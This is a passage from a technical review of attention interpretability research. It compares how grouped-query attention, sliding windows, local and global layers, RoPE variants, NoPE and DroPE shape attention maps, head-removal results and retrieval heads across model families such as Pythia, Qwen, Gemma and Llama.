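Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that GQA concentrates a model's mechanisms in very few heads. The study compares three sizes of Pythia, which uses MHA, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which uses GQA, on three tasks:

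- **Names.** The model reads that Mary and John went somewhere together and that John then gave something away. It should name Mary as the recipient.
- **Induction.** A sequence of random tokens contains a pair A B, and later A again. The model should predict B.
- **Facts.** The model completes statements such as "The capital of France is". There are 493 of these, and the study keeps those that a model gets right.

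For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads, removed them one after another, and counted how many removals it took to do 80 percent of the possible damage. The last column covers only facts that all three model sizes in a family get right.

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
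| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The study summarizes this as 1 to 6 removals for Qwen2.5 and 4 to 135 for Pythia, but its own figures give slightly wider ranges. The text says Qwen2.5-0.5B needed eight removals for facts, while the results table lists one, and Pythia needed as few as two for names. Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task to begin with, so its figure for that task means little. The contrast between the two families is still large, especially for facts.

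Venkatesh describes the removals as setting values to zero and notes that this affects every query head that shares them. The rankings are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads for names are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, and heads 6 to 11 share one set of values. In the other two Qwen models, the top five also fall within a single group. The top five results in each model therefore appear to come from the same removal.

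If each removal takes out a key-value head, it silences six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B have only two key-value heads per layer, so one removal takes out half of a layer's attention, compared with a sixteenth in Pythia-1.4B. Counting query heads instead of removals can reverse the induction result, because six removals in Qwen2.5-7B silence up to 42 query heads, while Pythia-6.9B needed 28. For facts, a gap remains, since seven query heads are still far fewer than 93.

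That gap might not be about facts. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the key-value head whose removal matters most is in the first layer, and within each model it is the same head for names and facts. These tasks have little in common beyond requiring the model to read the prompt. A more likely explanation than a shared circuit is that removing half or a quarter of the first layer's attention damages everything that follows.

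Other work shows how easily this can happen. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that in a small model with four layers of four heads, removing any first-layer head after training raised the loss by more than 3 nats. It attributed this to these heads' role in reading the input, and warned that setting a head to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found a component of one attention layer whose removal essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because it sets the usual size of the model's internal vectors. Removing the layer's other relevant output components only lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.498.

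A gentler method replaces a head's output with its average, which keeps any constant that later layers use. When *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) did this to the first-layer heads of a small model, the model's error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the model, which did no damage. But removing a middle head can't show whether first-layer heads are special. Removing the other first-layer key-value head would be more informative, as would measuring the loss on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the critical head for names is in the last layer and the one for facts is in the fifth. This counts against a general failure, because the two tasks depend on different places, at least in that model.

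A study of another GQA family had better controls and found less concentration. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, removed individual query heads from Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average. The model then had to answer questions about a sentence hidden in a long text. Removing the top five heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, and removing 50 lowered it to zero, though the model could still recall facts and do arithmetic. The task and the model differ from Venkatesh's, but GQA evidently doesn't force every mechanism into one or two heads.

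Venkatesh also reports that the important heads in Qwen2.5 are the same for both sets of facts, while those in the larger Pythia models change, and concludes that GQA circuits are more stable. But the two sets overlap much more for Qwen2.5. The shared facts make up 70 percent of the facts Qwen2.5-7B knows, but only 24 percent of those Pythia-6.9B knows. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92 percent, the number of removals didn't change either.

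The families also differ in ways other than key sharing. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, from different sources and with different tokenizers. The fact prompts were plain statements for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. The layers also differ in a way that could produce a first-layer bottleneck. In Qwen2.5, each layer's feed-forward step uses the output of its attention step, so damage to the first attention step immediately affects the first feed-forward step. Pythia runs the two steps in parallel, so its first feed-forward step is unaffected.

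Venkatesh considers GQA the simplest explanation, but acknowledges that the study can't fully separate architecture from training. He notes that only matched models, trained with and without GQA, could isolate its effect. Some of the 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues trained differ in their number of key-value heads, so part of this test is now possible.

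## What do sliding windows and alternating local and global layers change?

A head with a sliding window can attend only to the most recent tokens, unlike query heads that share keys, which can still attend to any earlier token. Its attention weights on tokens outside the window are exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. Developers accept this limit to save memory, since the layer no longer needs a token's key and value once the token has left the window.

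### The window mask

A head with a window of W tokens adds a number B(i, j) to each logit before the softmax. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) defines it as

B(i, j) = 0 if i − W < j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

The exponential of −∞ is 0, so tokens outside the window get no weight and drop out of the denominator. Suppose the example row with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a window of two tokens. The first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0, the second's rises from 0.24 to 0.73, and the third's rises from 0.09 to 0.27. The second token still has 2.72 times the weight of the third.

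Since the mask only deletes some weights and rescales the others, a researcher can compute its direct effect from a full-attention map. She sets everything outside the window to zero and divides each row by its new sum. She could do this to a Llama map before comparing it with a map from a local layer in Gemma. (The result isn't the map that Llama would produce with windows in every layer, because the inputs to later layers would change too.)

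Information can still travel further than W tokens, but it needs more than one layer. Suppose the window is 4,096 tokens and a name lies 6,000 tokens back. In an early layer, a token about halfway can attend to the name and copy it into its own vector. In a later layer, the final token can attend to that halfway token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, point out that each layer extends the reach by up to W tokens, which gives the model's 32 layers a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. A researcher who added up the final token's attention to the name would find none, because the weight on the attention maps would fall on the unremarkable halfway token.

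Mistral 7B doesn't seem to retrieve exact facts this way. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in repetitive filler text and asked for it at the end. The model retrieved the number in all 72 trials in which it was at most 4,089 tokens from the end, and in none of the 62 trials in which it was at least 4,098 tokens away. When they ran the same weights without the 4,096-token window, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the model retrieved the number at every distance they tried. Evidently, only the window's mask had prevented retrieval from farther away.

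Vaguer information, such as the topic of a text, may still pass through intermediate tokens. An exact number is harder to relay because an intermediate token would have to store it before the question makes it relevant.

Switching the window off does not always produce comparable attention maps, however. On prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, Mistral without its window failed all 30 trials and produced degenerate text, even when the number was nearby. The normal version still found every number inside the window at those lengths.

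### Which layers have a window

Most later designs keep some global layers. The table adds the number of global layers to the patterns from the first section, using data from Google's reports, *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Model | Order of layers | Window | Global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | all local | 4,096 | none of 32 |
| Gemma 2 27B | alternating | 4,096 | 23 of 46 |
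| Gemma 3 27B | five local, then one global | 1,024 | 10 of 62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | five local, then one global | 1,024 | 1 in 6 |
| OLMo 3 | three local, then one global | 4,096 | 1 in 4 |
| gpt-oss | alternating | 128 | 1 in 2 |

The smallest Gemma 4 model has four local layers for each global one. In Gemma 3 4B, every sixth layer is global (layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, counting from 1), and any layers after the last global one are local (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The same pattern gives the 27B model 10 global layers and 52 local ones. In OLMo 3, by contrast, the last layer is always global.

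Google's tests suggest that window size and the ratio of local to global layers barely affect average prediction. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes minimal changes in perplexity with up to seven local layers per global one. *Gemma 2* reports that shortening the trained 9B model's window from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens raised perplexity only from 1.63 to 1.64. But most next tokens depend mainly on nearby text, so an average over all tokens is a poor measure of the few predictions that need a distant fact.

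### Prompts shorter than the window

On a prompt of 800 tokens, Gemma 3's window removes nothing. A local head then computes its map just as a head with full attention would, so the mask can't directly cause any difference from Llama's maps. Any difference must come from training or from other settings. (Gemma 3's local and global layers also use different RoPE bases, for example, which affects prompts of every length.)

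To test whether the sliding-window mask causes a difference between two models, a researcher can measure both at several prompt lengths, some shorter than the window and some longer. The mask is the likely cause if the difference appears only when prompts are longer than the window, but it isn't directly responsible if the difference is the same at every length. Both models need to be tested at the same lengths, because attention weights also change with length under full attention. For gpt-oss, the shorter prompts would have to fit within 128 tokens, including any system prompt and chat formatting, which rules out most realistic tasks.

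The test is relevant to the earlier finding in *House of Cards* that Gemma 2 attends strongly to recent tokens. On prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, Gemma 2's windows could contribute to this only by affecting what the model learned in training.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on three Gemma 4 models answering questions about images. Each prompt contained text, then the image, then the question. At the normal resolution, an image takes up about 1,080 tokens, so the text before it lies outside the window when the model processes the question. Reducing the image to 261 tokens brings the whole prompt inside the window. The table shows how the question's attention changed in the local layers, averaged over heads, layers and 100 images.

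| Share of the question's attention | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the image | 0.00 → 0.38 | 0.00 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.49 |
| Image | 0.55 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.60 → 0.14 |
| Strongest image token | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.03 |

At normal resolution, much of the local layers' attention apparently went to the picture only because the earlier text was out of reach. A reader who saw only those maps would conclude that the local layers concentrate on the picture. The experiment made the image coarser as well as smaller, but a coarser image wouldn't obviously send a third to half of the attention to the text before it.

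Some of the difference between local and global layers probably remained. At normal resolution, a formatting token near the start of the prompt received 10 to 22 percent of the question's attention in Gemma 4's global layers. In the local layers, it received little even when it was inside the window. The mask can't explain that difference, so it must come from training or another setting.

### What imposed zeros do to averages

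On longer prompts, the zeros distort most summary measures. Suppose a study measures how much attention mass the final token gives to a fact 5,000 tokens back, and averages this over all heads and layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the 52 local layers contribute nothing. If the heads in the 10 global layers give the fact a mass of 0.06 on average, the figure for the model is

(10 × 0.06 + 52 × 0) / 62 = 0.0097

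A full-attention model whose layers all behaved like those ten would score 0.06, which is 6.2 times as much. This factor is the number of layers divided by the number of global layers, so it is 2 for Gemma 2 and gpt-oss and 4 for OLMo 3.

The layers of a full-attention model don't all retrieve equally, so multiplying Gemma's score by 6.2 would not be a sound correction. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found few strong retrieval heads in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, and almost all of them were in the second half of the layers. If only half of a full-attention model's layers behaved like Gemma's global ones and the rest contributed nothing, the factor would fall to 3.1. If a 62-layer model did all its retrieval in ten such layers, its average would equal Gemma's. Studies can avoid the problem by reporting local and global layers separately.

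Matching layers by relative depth has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Most of Llama's layers would be matched with local layers in Gemma 3, and shifting a match by one layer can switch it between local and global attention. For example, a method that reads Gemma 3's attention scores gets local maps from layer 5 but global maps from layer 6.

Grouping layers into depth bins can also create misleading patterns. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, 8 of them global. With the ten depth bins that Maiorca and colleagues use, its first and sixth bins would contain no global layer, so attention to distant tokens would seem to disappear at the start of the model and again just past the middle. The 27B model would not show this pattern, because each bin would contain exactly one global layer.

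### Entropy and the first token

Entropy is highest when a head spreads its weight evenly, so for a single head with a window of W tokens, the limit at position i is

maximum entropy = ln min(i, W) nats

At position 32,768, a global head's attention entropy can reach 10.40 nats. The maximum for a local head is 8.32 nats with a window of 4,096 tokens, 6.93 with 1,024, and 4.85 with 128. This limit matters mainly for heads that attend broadly, since a head that puts most of its weight on a few recent tokens stays far below it.

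Dividing entropy by its maximum doesn't make the models comparable. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 500 tokens has an entropy of 6.21 nats with or without a window of 1,024 tokens. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.60 for a global head at position 32,768 and 0.90 for a local one, though both attend to the same text.

The mask can also raise entropy, because it hides the first token from most later tokens. In a text of 32,768 tokens, only the first 1,024 rows of a local map in Gemma 3, about 3 percent, can give the first token any weight. A head that gives the first token 0.9 of its weight and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the latest 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 1.02 nats. If the first token leaves the window and the other logits stay the same, the entropy rises to 6.91 nats.

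In a trained model, the freed attention weight need not spread so evenly. In Gemma 4's local layers at normal resolution, a few image tokens received much of it, and Zhang and colleagues found that they dominated the heads' output. In the full-attention models they tested, similar image tokens received much of the attention to the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output.

### Where retrieval and induction heads appear

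Retrieval heads attend to a needed fact far back in the text so that the model can copy it. In a local-global model, only heads in the global layers can do this when the fact lies beyond the local window, because the mask blocks attention to it in the local layers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, therefore looked for retrieval heads only in the global layers of Gemma 3 12B and 27B. They ranked heads by the attention from the question to the relevant evidence, minus the attention from the meaningless question "N/A" to the same evidence. Of the top 39 heads in the instruction-tuned 12B model, 34 were also among the top heads before instruction tuning. Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process images, shared 46 of its top 58 heads with the text-only Qwen3-8B.

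Gemma's retrieval heads seem slightly more stable than Qwen's on these figures, but the study selected a much larger share of Gemma's eligible heads. It took the top 5 percent of all heads in each model, which is 58 of Qwen's 1,152 eligible heads but 39 of the 128 heads in Gemma's global layers, or 30 percent. Two random selections would therefore share about 12 heads in Gemma, compared with about 3 in Qwen. The study also measures how concentrated retrieval is by dividing by all heads, which makes Gemma's retrieval look more concentrated than it is among the heads that can retrieve. The researchers present their head-removal experiments mostly for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the evidence for Gemma's retrieval heads rests mainly on attention patterns.

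Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have better evidence, in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, about which layers bring in distant information. They trained small models that alternate global layers with local ones, using windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and one model with full attention throughout. They hid an item in a long text and trained a classifier at each layer to identify it from the final token's vector. In the alternating models, almost all of the rise in accuracy came at global layers in the middle of the model. In the full-attention model, accuracy rose continuously across the middle layers. When they limited the global layers to about 2,048 tokens, predictions on long texts became much worse, which confirms that the models needed those layers for distant information.

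Retrieval heads follow a less regular pattern when no mask constrains them. *HydraHead* (2026) found them scattered across layers in Qwen3-1.7B, which uses full attention in every layer, and removing roughly the top 1 percent of heads made retrieval collapse. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) adds windows to trained full-attention models and tests which layers most need full attention restored. The selected layers came from early, middle and late in the model. That spread doesn't quite match the finding that retrieval heads sit in the second half of the larger Qwen3 models, but a layer can depend on distant tokens for reasons other than retrieving a fact.

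Induction heads can work within a sliding window if the sequence they continue is recent enough to fall inside it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identified a strong induction head in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B and others in layers 4, 17 and 22. Because the model alternates local and global layers, only two of these four layers are global, and a comparison limited to global layers would miss the heads in the other two.

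Readers also need to know whether a study counts layers from 0 or 1. The introspection study from the first section found its heads in layer 29 of Gemma 3 12B, which is one of the model's eight global layers if the count starts at 0 but a local layer if it starts at 1.

### Comparing only the global layers

Comparing only Gemma's global layers with a full-attention model is still better than comparing all layers. It avoids the zeros and the lower maximum entropy that the sliding window imposes, and it includes only layers that can attend to the first token from any position. But Gemma's global layers were trained alongside local ones. A layer in Llama may have to track nearby words as well as retrieve distant facts, while Gemma's local layers can handle much of the nearby work. Gemma's global heads could therefore look more specialized than Llama's even if both models retrieve facts in the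 same way.

Qiao and colleagues found that window size influences what global layers learn. Their models all used the same global layer design, but retrieval heads formed later in models with larger windows. They argue that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the global layers to attend further back. Performance on long texts became similar after enough training, so the effect may be small in fully trained models, but it could matter more when comparing early checkpoints.

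Local layers also affect global maps during inference, because they supply the vectors from which global layers compute queries and keys. In gpt-oss, *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) shifted the vectors at layer 10, a local layer, along a chosen direction. On all 30 test prompts, this changed how strongly the next three global layers attended to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract weight regardless of the text's content. Shifts in random directions typically had almost no effect. In a pilot test, an intervention at layer 8, which is also local, did almost nothing, so the influence depends on the particular layer. Excluding local layers from a comparison does not remove their influence on the global maps.

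## How does the encoding of position shape where heads look?

A sliding window stops a head from attending beyond a fixed distance. Within that limit, position encoding controls how distance affects the logits. Without position encoding, a word 3 tokens back and the same word 3,000 tokens back would get the same logit, unless earlier layers had made their vectors different. Most model families use RoPE, but they differ in how fast it rotates, how much of each head it rotates and which layers use it.

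### A sum of cosines

RoPE splits a query of width d into d/2 pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It does the same with keys. At position i, it turns pair m by an angle of i × ω(m), where

ω(m) = b^(−2(m − 1)/d) radians per token

and b is the RoPE base. The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token whatever the base, and each later pair turns more slowly.

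As with whole vectors, the dot product of two arrows is their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. RoPE adds i × ω(m) to the query's angle and j × ω(m) to the key's, so the angle between them changes by (i − j) × ω(m). Adding up all the pairs gives the logit:

s(i, j) = c × Σ |q_m(i)| × |k_m(j)| × cos[(i − j) ω(m) + φ_m(i, j)]

Here |q_m(i)| and |k_m(j)| are the lengths of the two arrows in pair m, and φ_m(i, j) is the angle between them before RoPE turns them. RoPE therefore affects the logit only through the distance i − j.

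Suppose a head uses only the first pair, and the query and key arrows point the same way. The cosine is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. With an offset φ of −1, the peak moves to distance 1, so the head scores the previous token highest. One pair can't clearly distinguish that token from more distant ones, because the cosine is back up to 0.96 at distance 7. With a head width of 128 and a base of 10,000, if the next two pairs also peak at distance 1, their cosines at distance 7 are only 0.46 and −0.21. Several fast pairs together can therefore distinguish the previous token.

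*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) shows that RoPE makes attention fade with distance only in special cases, such as when all queries and keys are the same vector, although it is often described as doing so in general. For random queries and keys, the average logit is zero at every distance. For any query and distance, some key gives the highest logit at exactly that distance. So if attention fades with distance in a RoPE model's map, the model has learned that pattern.

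### What the base changes

The base mostly affects the slow pairs. The table shows how far the slowest pair turns in a head of width 128, and the resulting cosine between the query and key arrows if they start out aligned.

| Base | Turn over 8,192 tokens | Cosine | Turn over 131,072 tokens | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Llama 2) | 0.95 radians | 0.58 | 15.1 radians | −0.84 |
| 500,000 (Llama 3) | 0.02 radians | 1.00 | 0.32 radians | 0.95 |
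| 1,000,000 (Qwen2.5) | 0.01 radians | 1.00 | 0.16 radians | 0.99 |

If this pair adds 10 to the logit at distance 0, then at distance 8,192 it adds 5.8 with a base of 10,000 and almost 10 with a base of 500,000. If nothing else differs, the distant token's weight relative to nearby tokens is about 60 times as large with the larger base.

No fixed query or key matrix can change how fast a rotary pair of dimensions turns, so the weights can't compensate for a change in the rotary base as they can for a constant scaling factor. But a model can move information to a different pair. For example, the 45th of 64 pairs in Llama 3 turns about as fast as the slowest pair in Llama 2.

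Models do seem to place information according to the base. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-3, one pair in a head often has much longer arrows than the others at nearly every position. Counting from 0, this dominant pair was on average number 54 of 64 in Llama 2 and number 43 in Llama 3. The researchers roughly predict its number from the base and the training length by choosing the pair whose cosine varies most over that length, which is the pair that turns about 0.58 of a full circle. The predictions are 49 for Llama 2 and 38 for Llama 3, which matches the shift between the two models but is slightly too low for both.

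They also trained small models on the same text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and changed only the base. The dominant pair was number 46 with a base of 10,000, number 18 with 500,000 and number 11 with 1 million. Perplexity hardly changed (19.53, 19.55 and 19.59). A researcher who compared these models' queries entry by entry would find large differences that reflect only the base.

Gemma 3 uses two bases, 10,000 in local layers and 1 million in global layers. In a head of width 128, pair 33 turns by 0.01 radians per token in a local layer and 0.001 in a global one. At a distance of 100 tokens, aligned arrows in that pair keep 0.54 of their score in the local layer and more than 0.99 in the global one. Applying a window mask to a full-attention map, as the previous section suggested, therefore removes only part of the architectural difference between that map and one from a Gemma 3 local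 layer.

### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

To find out which pairs a trained model uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average arrow length of each pair in Gemma 7B. A pair with short arrows can't add much to the logit. The slow pairs had the longest arrows in every layer, and the fast pairs mattered most in the first and last layers.

Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, apparently regardless of what the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can make such a pattern arbitrarily sharp. In their construction of a previous-token head, the key is the same vector at every position, and the query is that vector turned back by one token's rotation. This is the offset of −1 from the example above, applied to every pair at its own speed. They report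 that Gemma's heads closely resemble this construction, and that results from Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with it.

Some heads combine the two kinds of pairs. One head in Gemma 7B attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token, and otherwise to the first token of the text. It uses fast pairs to detect the apostrophe just before it. The researchers think that a band of slow pairs produces the attention to the first token. (Whether RoPE causes attention sinks more generally is a matter for the next section.)

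Since the fastest pair turns at the same speed with any base, previous-token heads should look similar across RoPE families. Differences in base should show up mainly in heads that match content over long distances. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* with YaRN, which hardly changes the fast pairs but slows down the slow ones. They used YaRN to double the context length of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average attention pattern of a positional head stayed nearly the same, but in a head that retrieves content, attention weight shifted substantially among the tokens around a hidden fact. They show only one head of each kind, so the example doesn't show how common the effect is.

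### Rotating part of a head

Partial RoPE rotates some entries of each query and key and leaves the rest unchanged. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the full formula for the resulting logit, which is the sum of a part that depends on distance and a part that doesn't. The unrotated entries contribute the second part, an ordinary dot product that scores a matching token equally at any distance.

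Models differ in the share of each head's dimensions that they rotate. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 percent for Pythia and Qwen3-Next, 40 percent for Microsoft's Phi-2, 50 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B, and 100 percent for Llama and most Qwen models.

Two designs can rotate the same percentage of a head and still differ in how slowly their slowest pairs of dimensions turn. Pythia rotates a quarter of each head and spreads the whole range of speeds over that quarter. With a head width of 128 and a base of 10,000, its slowest pair turns by 0.0002 radians per token. Barbero and colleagues propose p-RoPE, which keeps the original speeds but stops rotating the slowest pairs. If p-RoPE rotates a quarter of the same head, the slowest pair that still rotates turns by 0.12 radians per token, about 650 times as fast as Pythia's.

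p-RoPE leaves the slowest pairs unrotated because even they turn far enough to spoil a match if the text is long enough. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and measured a perplexity of 4.46 with full RoPE, 4.44 when only the fastest three quarters of pairs rotated, 4.53 with only the fastest quarter, and 4.86 with no rotation. The gain over full RoPE is tiny, and the models trained on only 8,000 tokens at a time, a length at which rotation does little harm to the slow pairs.

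Khan and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Rotating about 10 percent of each head roughly matched the loss of full RoPE, although there was a small gap on longer texts. Rotating only two entries per head, or none, gave a higher loss.

### Layers without position encoding

Some models, such as Llama 4, have layers with no explicit position encoding (NoPE). Cohere has trained matched RoPE, NoPE and hybrid models, which a later section covers.

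A NoPE head can still get some information about position from the causal mask. If a text starts with a special token and a head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens the mask allows, the special token gets a weight of 1/i at position i. Later layers can then compute the position from that token's share of the head's output.

But a NoPE head can't produce a previous-token pattern by itself on every text. If a text repeats a token, all the copies start with the same vector and get the same logit, so the head can't give the most recent copy more weight than the others. Gelberg and colleagues extend the argument to whole models. If every token in the input is identical, every head in every layer of a NoPE model gives equal weight to all the positions it can attend to. In a RoPE model, heads can still give more weight to some distances than others on the same input.

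They also use this to explain why NoPE models learn more slowly. Before training, the vectors of different tokens are all close to zero and so nearly alike. The attention maps are therefore almost uniform, and the gradients that would create positional patterns are small. At the start of training, they measured much larger gradients toward current-token and previous-token patterns with RoPE, especially in deeper layers. A comparison of early checkpoints could therefore find fewer positional heads in a NoPE model only because those heads take longer to form.

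Gelberg and colleagues then tried using RoPE only for the first part of training. Their method, DroPE, removes RoPE from every layer of a trained model and continues training briefly at the original text length. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and 2 billion without. It matched the perplexity of a model that used RoPE for all 16 billion tokens and did better than one that never used it. SmolLM-360M, a finished model, regained over 95 percent of its performance after less than 5 billion tokens of training with DroPE, under 1 percent of its original training.

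DroPE also helped with longer texts. At twice the training length, the half-billion-parameter DroPE model retrieved the right one of several hidden facts in 41.6 percent of trials, compared with 36.2 percent for the NoPE model and zero for the RoPE model.

Finished DroPE and NoPE models use the same attention formula, so a table of architectures would list them as identical. They perform differently because the DroPE model first trained with RoPE. To explain a difference between two models' attention maps, a researcher may therefore need to know how each architecture changed during training as well as its final form.

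### Very large entries in queries and keys

RoPE also seems to affect how much the entries of a head's queries and keys vary in size. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that a few of these entries are far larger than the rest in RoPE models. The paper calls an entry "massive" if its size over a whole text is more than five times the average for that head. Massive entries tend to be in similar places in different heads. They don't occur in the values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, or in GPT-2 and OPT, two older families without RoPE.

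The researchers tested what the entries do by replacing the largest one in each head with an average value while the model read the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy before and after.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey in a prompt of up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81 → 15 | 77 → 4 | 87 → 16 |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 95 → 2 | 95 → 11 | 97 → 7 |
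| Say whether a city is in a given country | 100 → 76 | 99 → 88 | 98 → 82 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the massive entries matter for understanding the prompt and much less for recalling stored facts. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing should score about 50 percent on the last two tasks, so scores of 2 to 11 percent on film reviews suggest that the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. On the city questions, the models lost roughly a quarter to a half of their lead over guessing. Replacing the smallest entries instead did almost no harm, but this is a weak control because those entries add little to the dot product.

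The comparison with GPT-2 and OPT can't establish that RoPE causes the massive entries, because those models differ from Llama in many other ways. Comparing a model with its DroPE version is a closer test, since the two share most of their training. In Llama 2 7B, DroPE reduced the number of massive entries by 39 percent in the queries and 11 percent in the keys. Replacing the largest entry in each head cut passkey retrieval from 100 percent to 0 in the original model but left it at 60 percent in the DroPE version.

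Many large entries remain after RoPE is removed, but the DroPE version no longer seems to rely on them to find a passkey. That fits the idea that training with RoPE creates the entries and the rotation makes the model depend on them. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 20 passkey trials and one pair of models. The DroPE version also had 20 billion tokens of extra training, so a proper control would give the original the same extra training with RoPE left on.

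### Retrieval heads in four models

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested whether RoPE affects retrieval heads, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a random five-character passphrase hidden in text from a book and ended with a request for it. Bayram fixed the text and the passphrase's position before tokenization and kept only prompts whose length suited all four models, so differences between the models can't come from different test texts.

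A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10 percent of prompts, it gave its highest attention weight to a token in the passphrase sentence at the point where the model had to answer.

| Model | Key sharing | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Difference in dimension size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MHA | 10,000 | 42 of 1,024 | 0.47, not significant |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GQA | 500,000 | 47 of 1,024 | 0.07, not significant |
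| Qwen2.5 7B | GQA | 1,000,000 | 59 of 784 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | MHA | 500,000 | 87 of 1,024 | 0.50 |

Models with a larger base did not tend to have fewer retrieval heads in this sample. No two of the models differ only in their base, so this is evidence against a strong harmful effect but doesn't rule out a weak one.

Bayram then removed heads in two of the models by setting their output to zero. In OLMo 2, removing the 87 retrieval heads lowered the share of passphrases the model got right from 1.00 to 0.00. In Qwen2.5, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered it to 0.58. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had no effect in either model. The detected heads were necessary for perfect recall, but in Qwen2.5 the detector evidently missed some heads that could also retrieve the passphrases.

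The last column of the table compares the size of query dimensions in retrieval heads and other heads, with d as the difference in standard deviations. Bayram measured the size of each dimension by adding up the absolute weights that produce it. Retrieval heads had smaller dimensions in Qwen2.5 and larger ones in OLMo 2, and both results were stable over three random seeds for the test prompts. Llama 3.1 has the same base as OLMo 2 but showed no difference, so the base alone can't explain the pattern. Llama 2's result was significant when Bayram treated its heads as independent (p = 0.000007), but not when the test compared heads only within their own layers (p = 0.43).

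Bayram leaves open whether architecture, data or tokenizer explains the opposite signs. OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 compute queries differently, and this architectural difference affects the measure itself. OLMo 2 normalizes its queries after computing them, so the size of the weights doesn't directly set the size of the query. Qwen2.5 doesn't normalize its queries, but it adds a constant vector to each one, which the measure leaves out. Weights of the same size can therefore have different effects on the logits in the two models, even if their retrieval heads work in the same way.

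### Zeroing the slow dimensions

Bayram next zeroed some of the 128 dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo 2. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long, with the passphrase in the middle. The table shows the share of passphrases that the model still got right.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slowest-rotating | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
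| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

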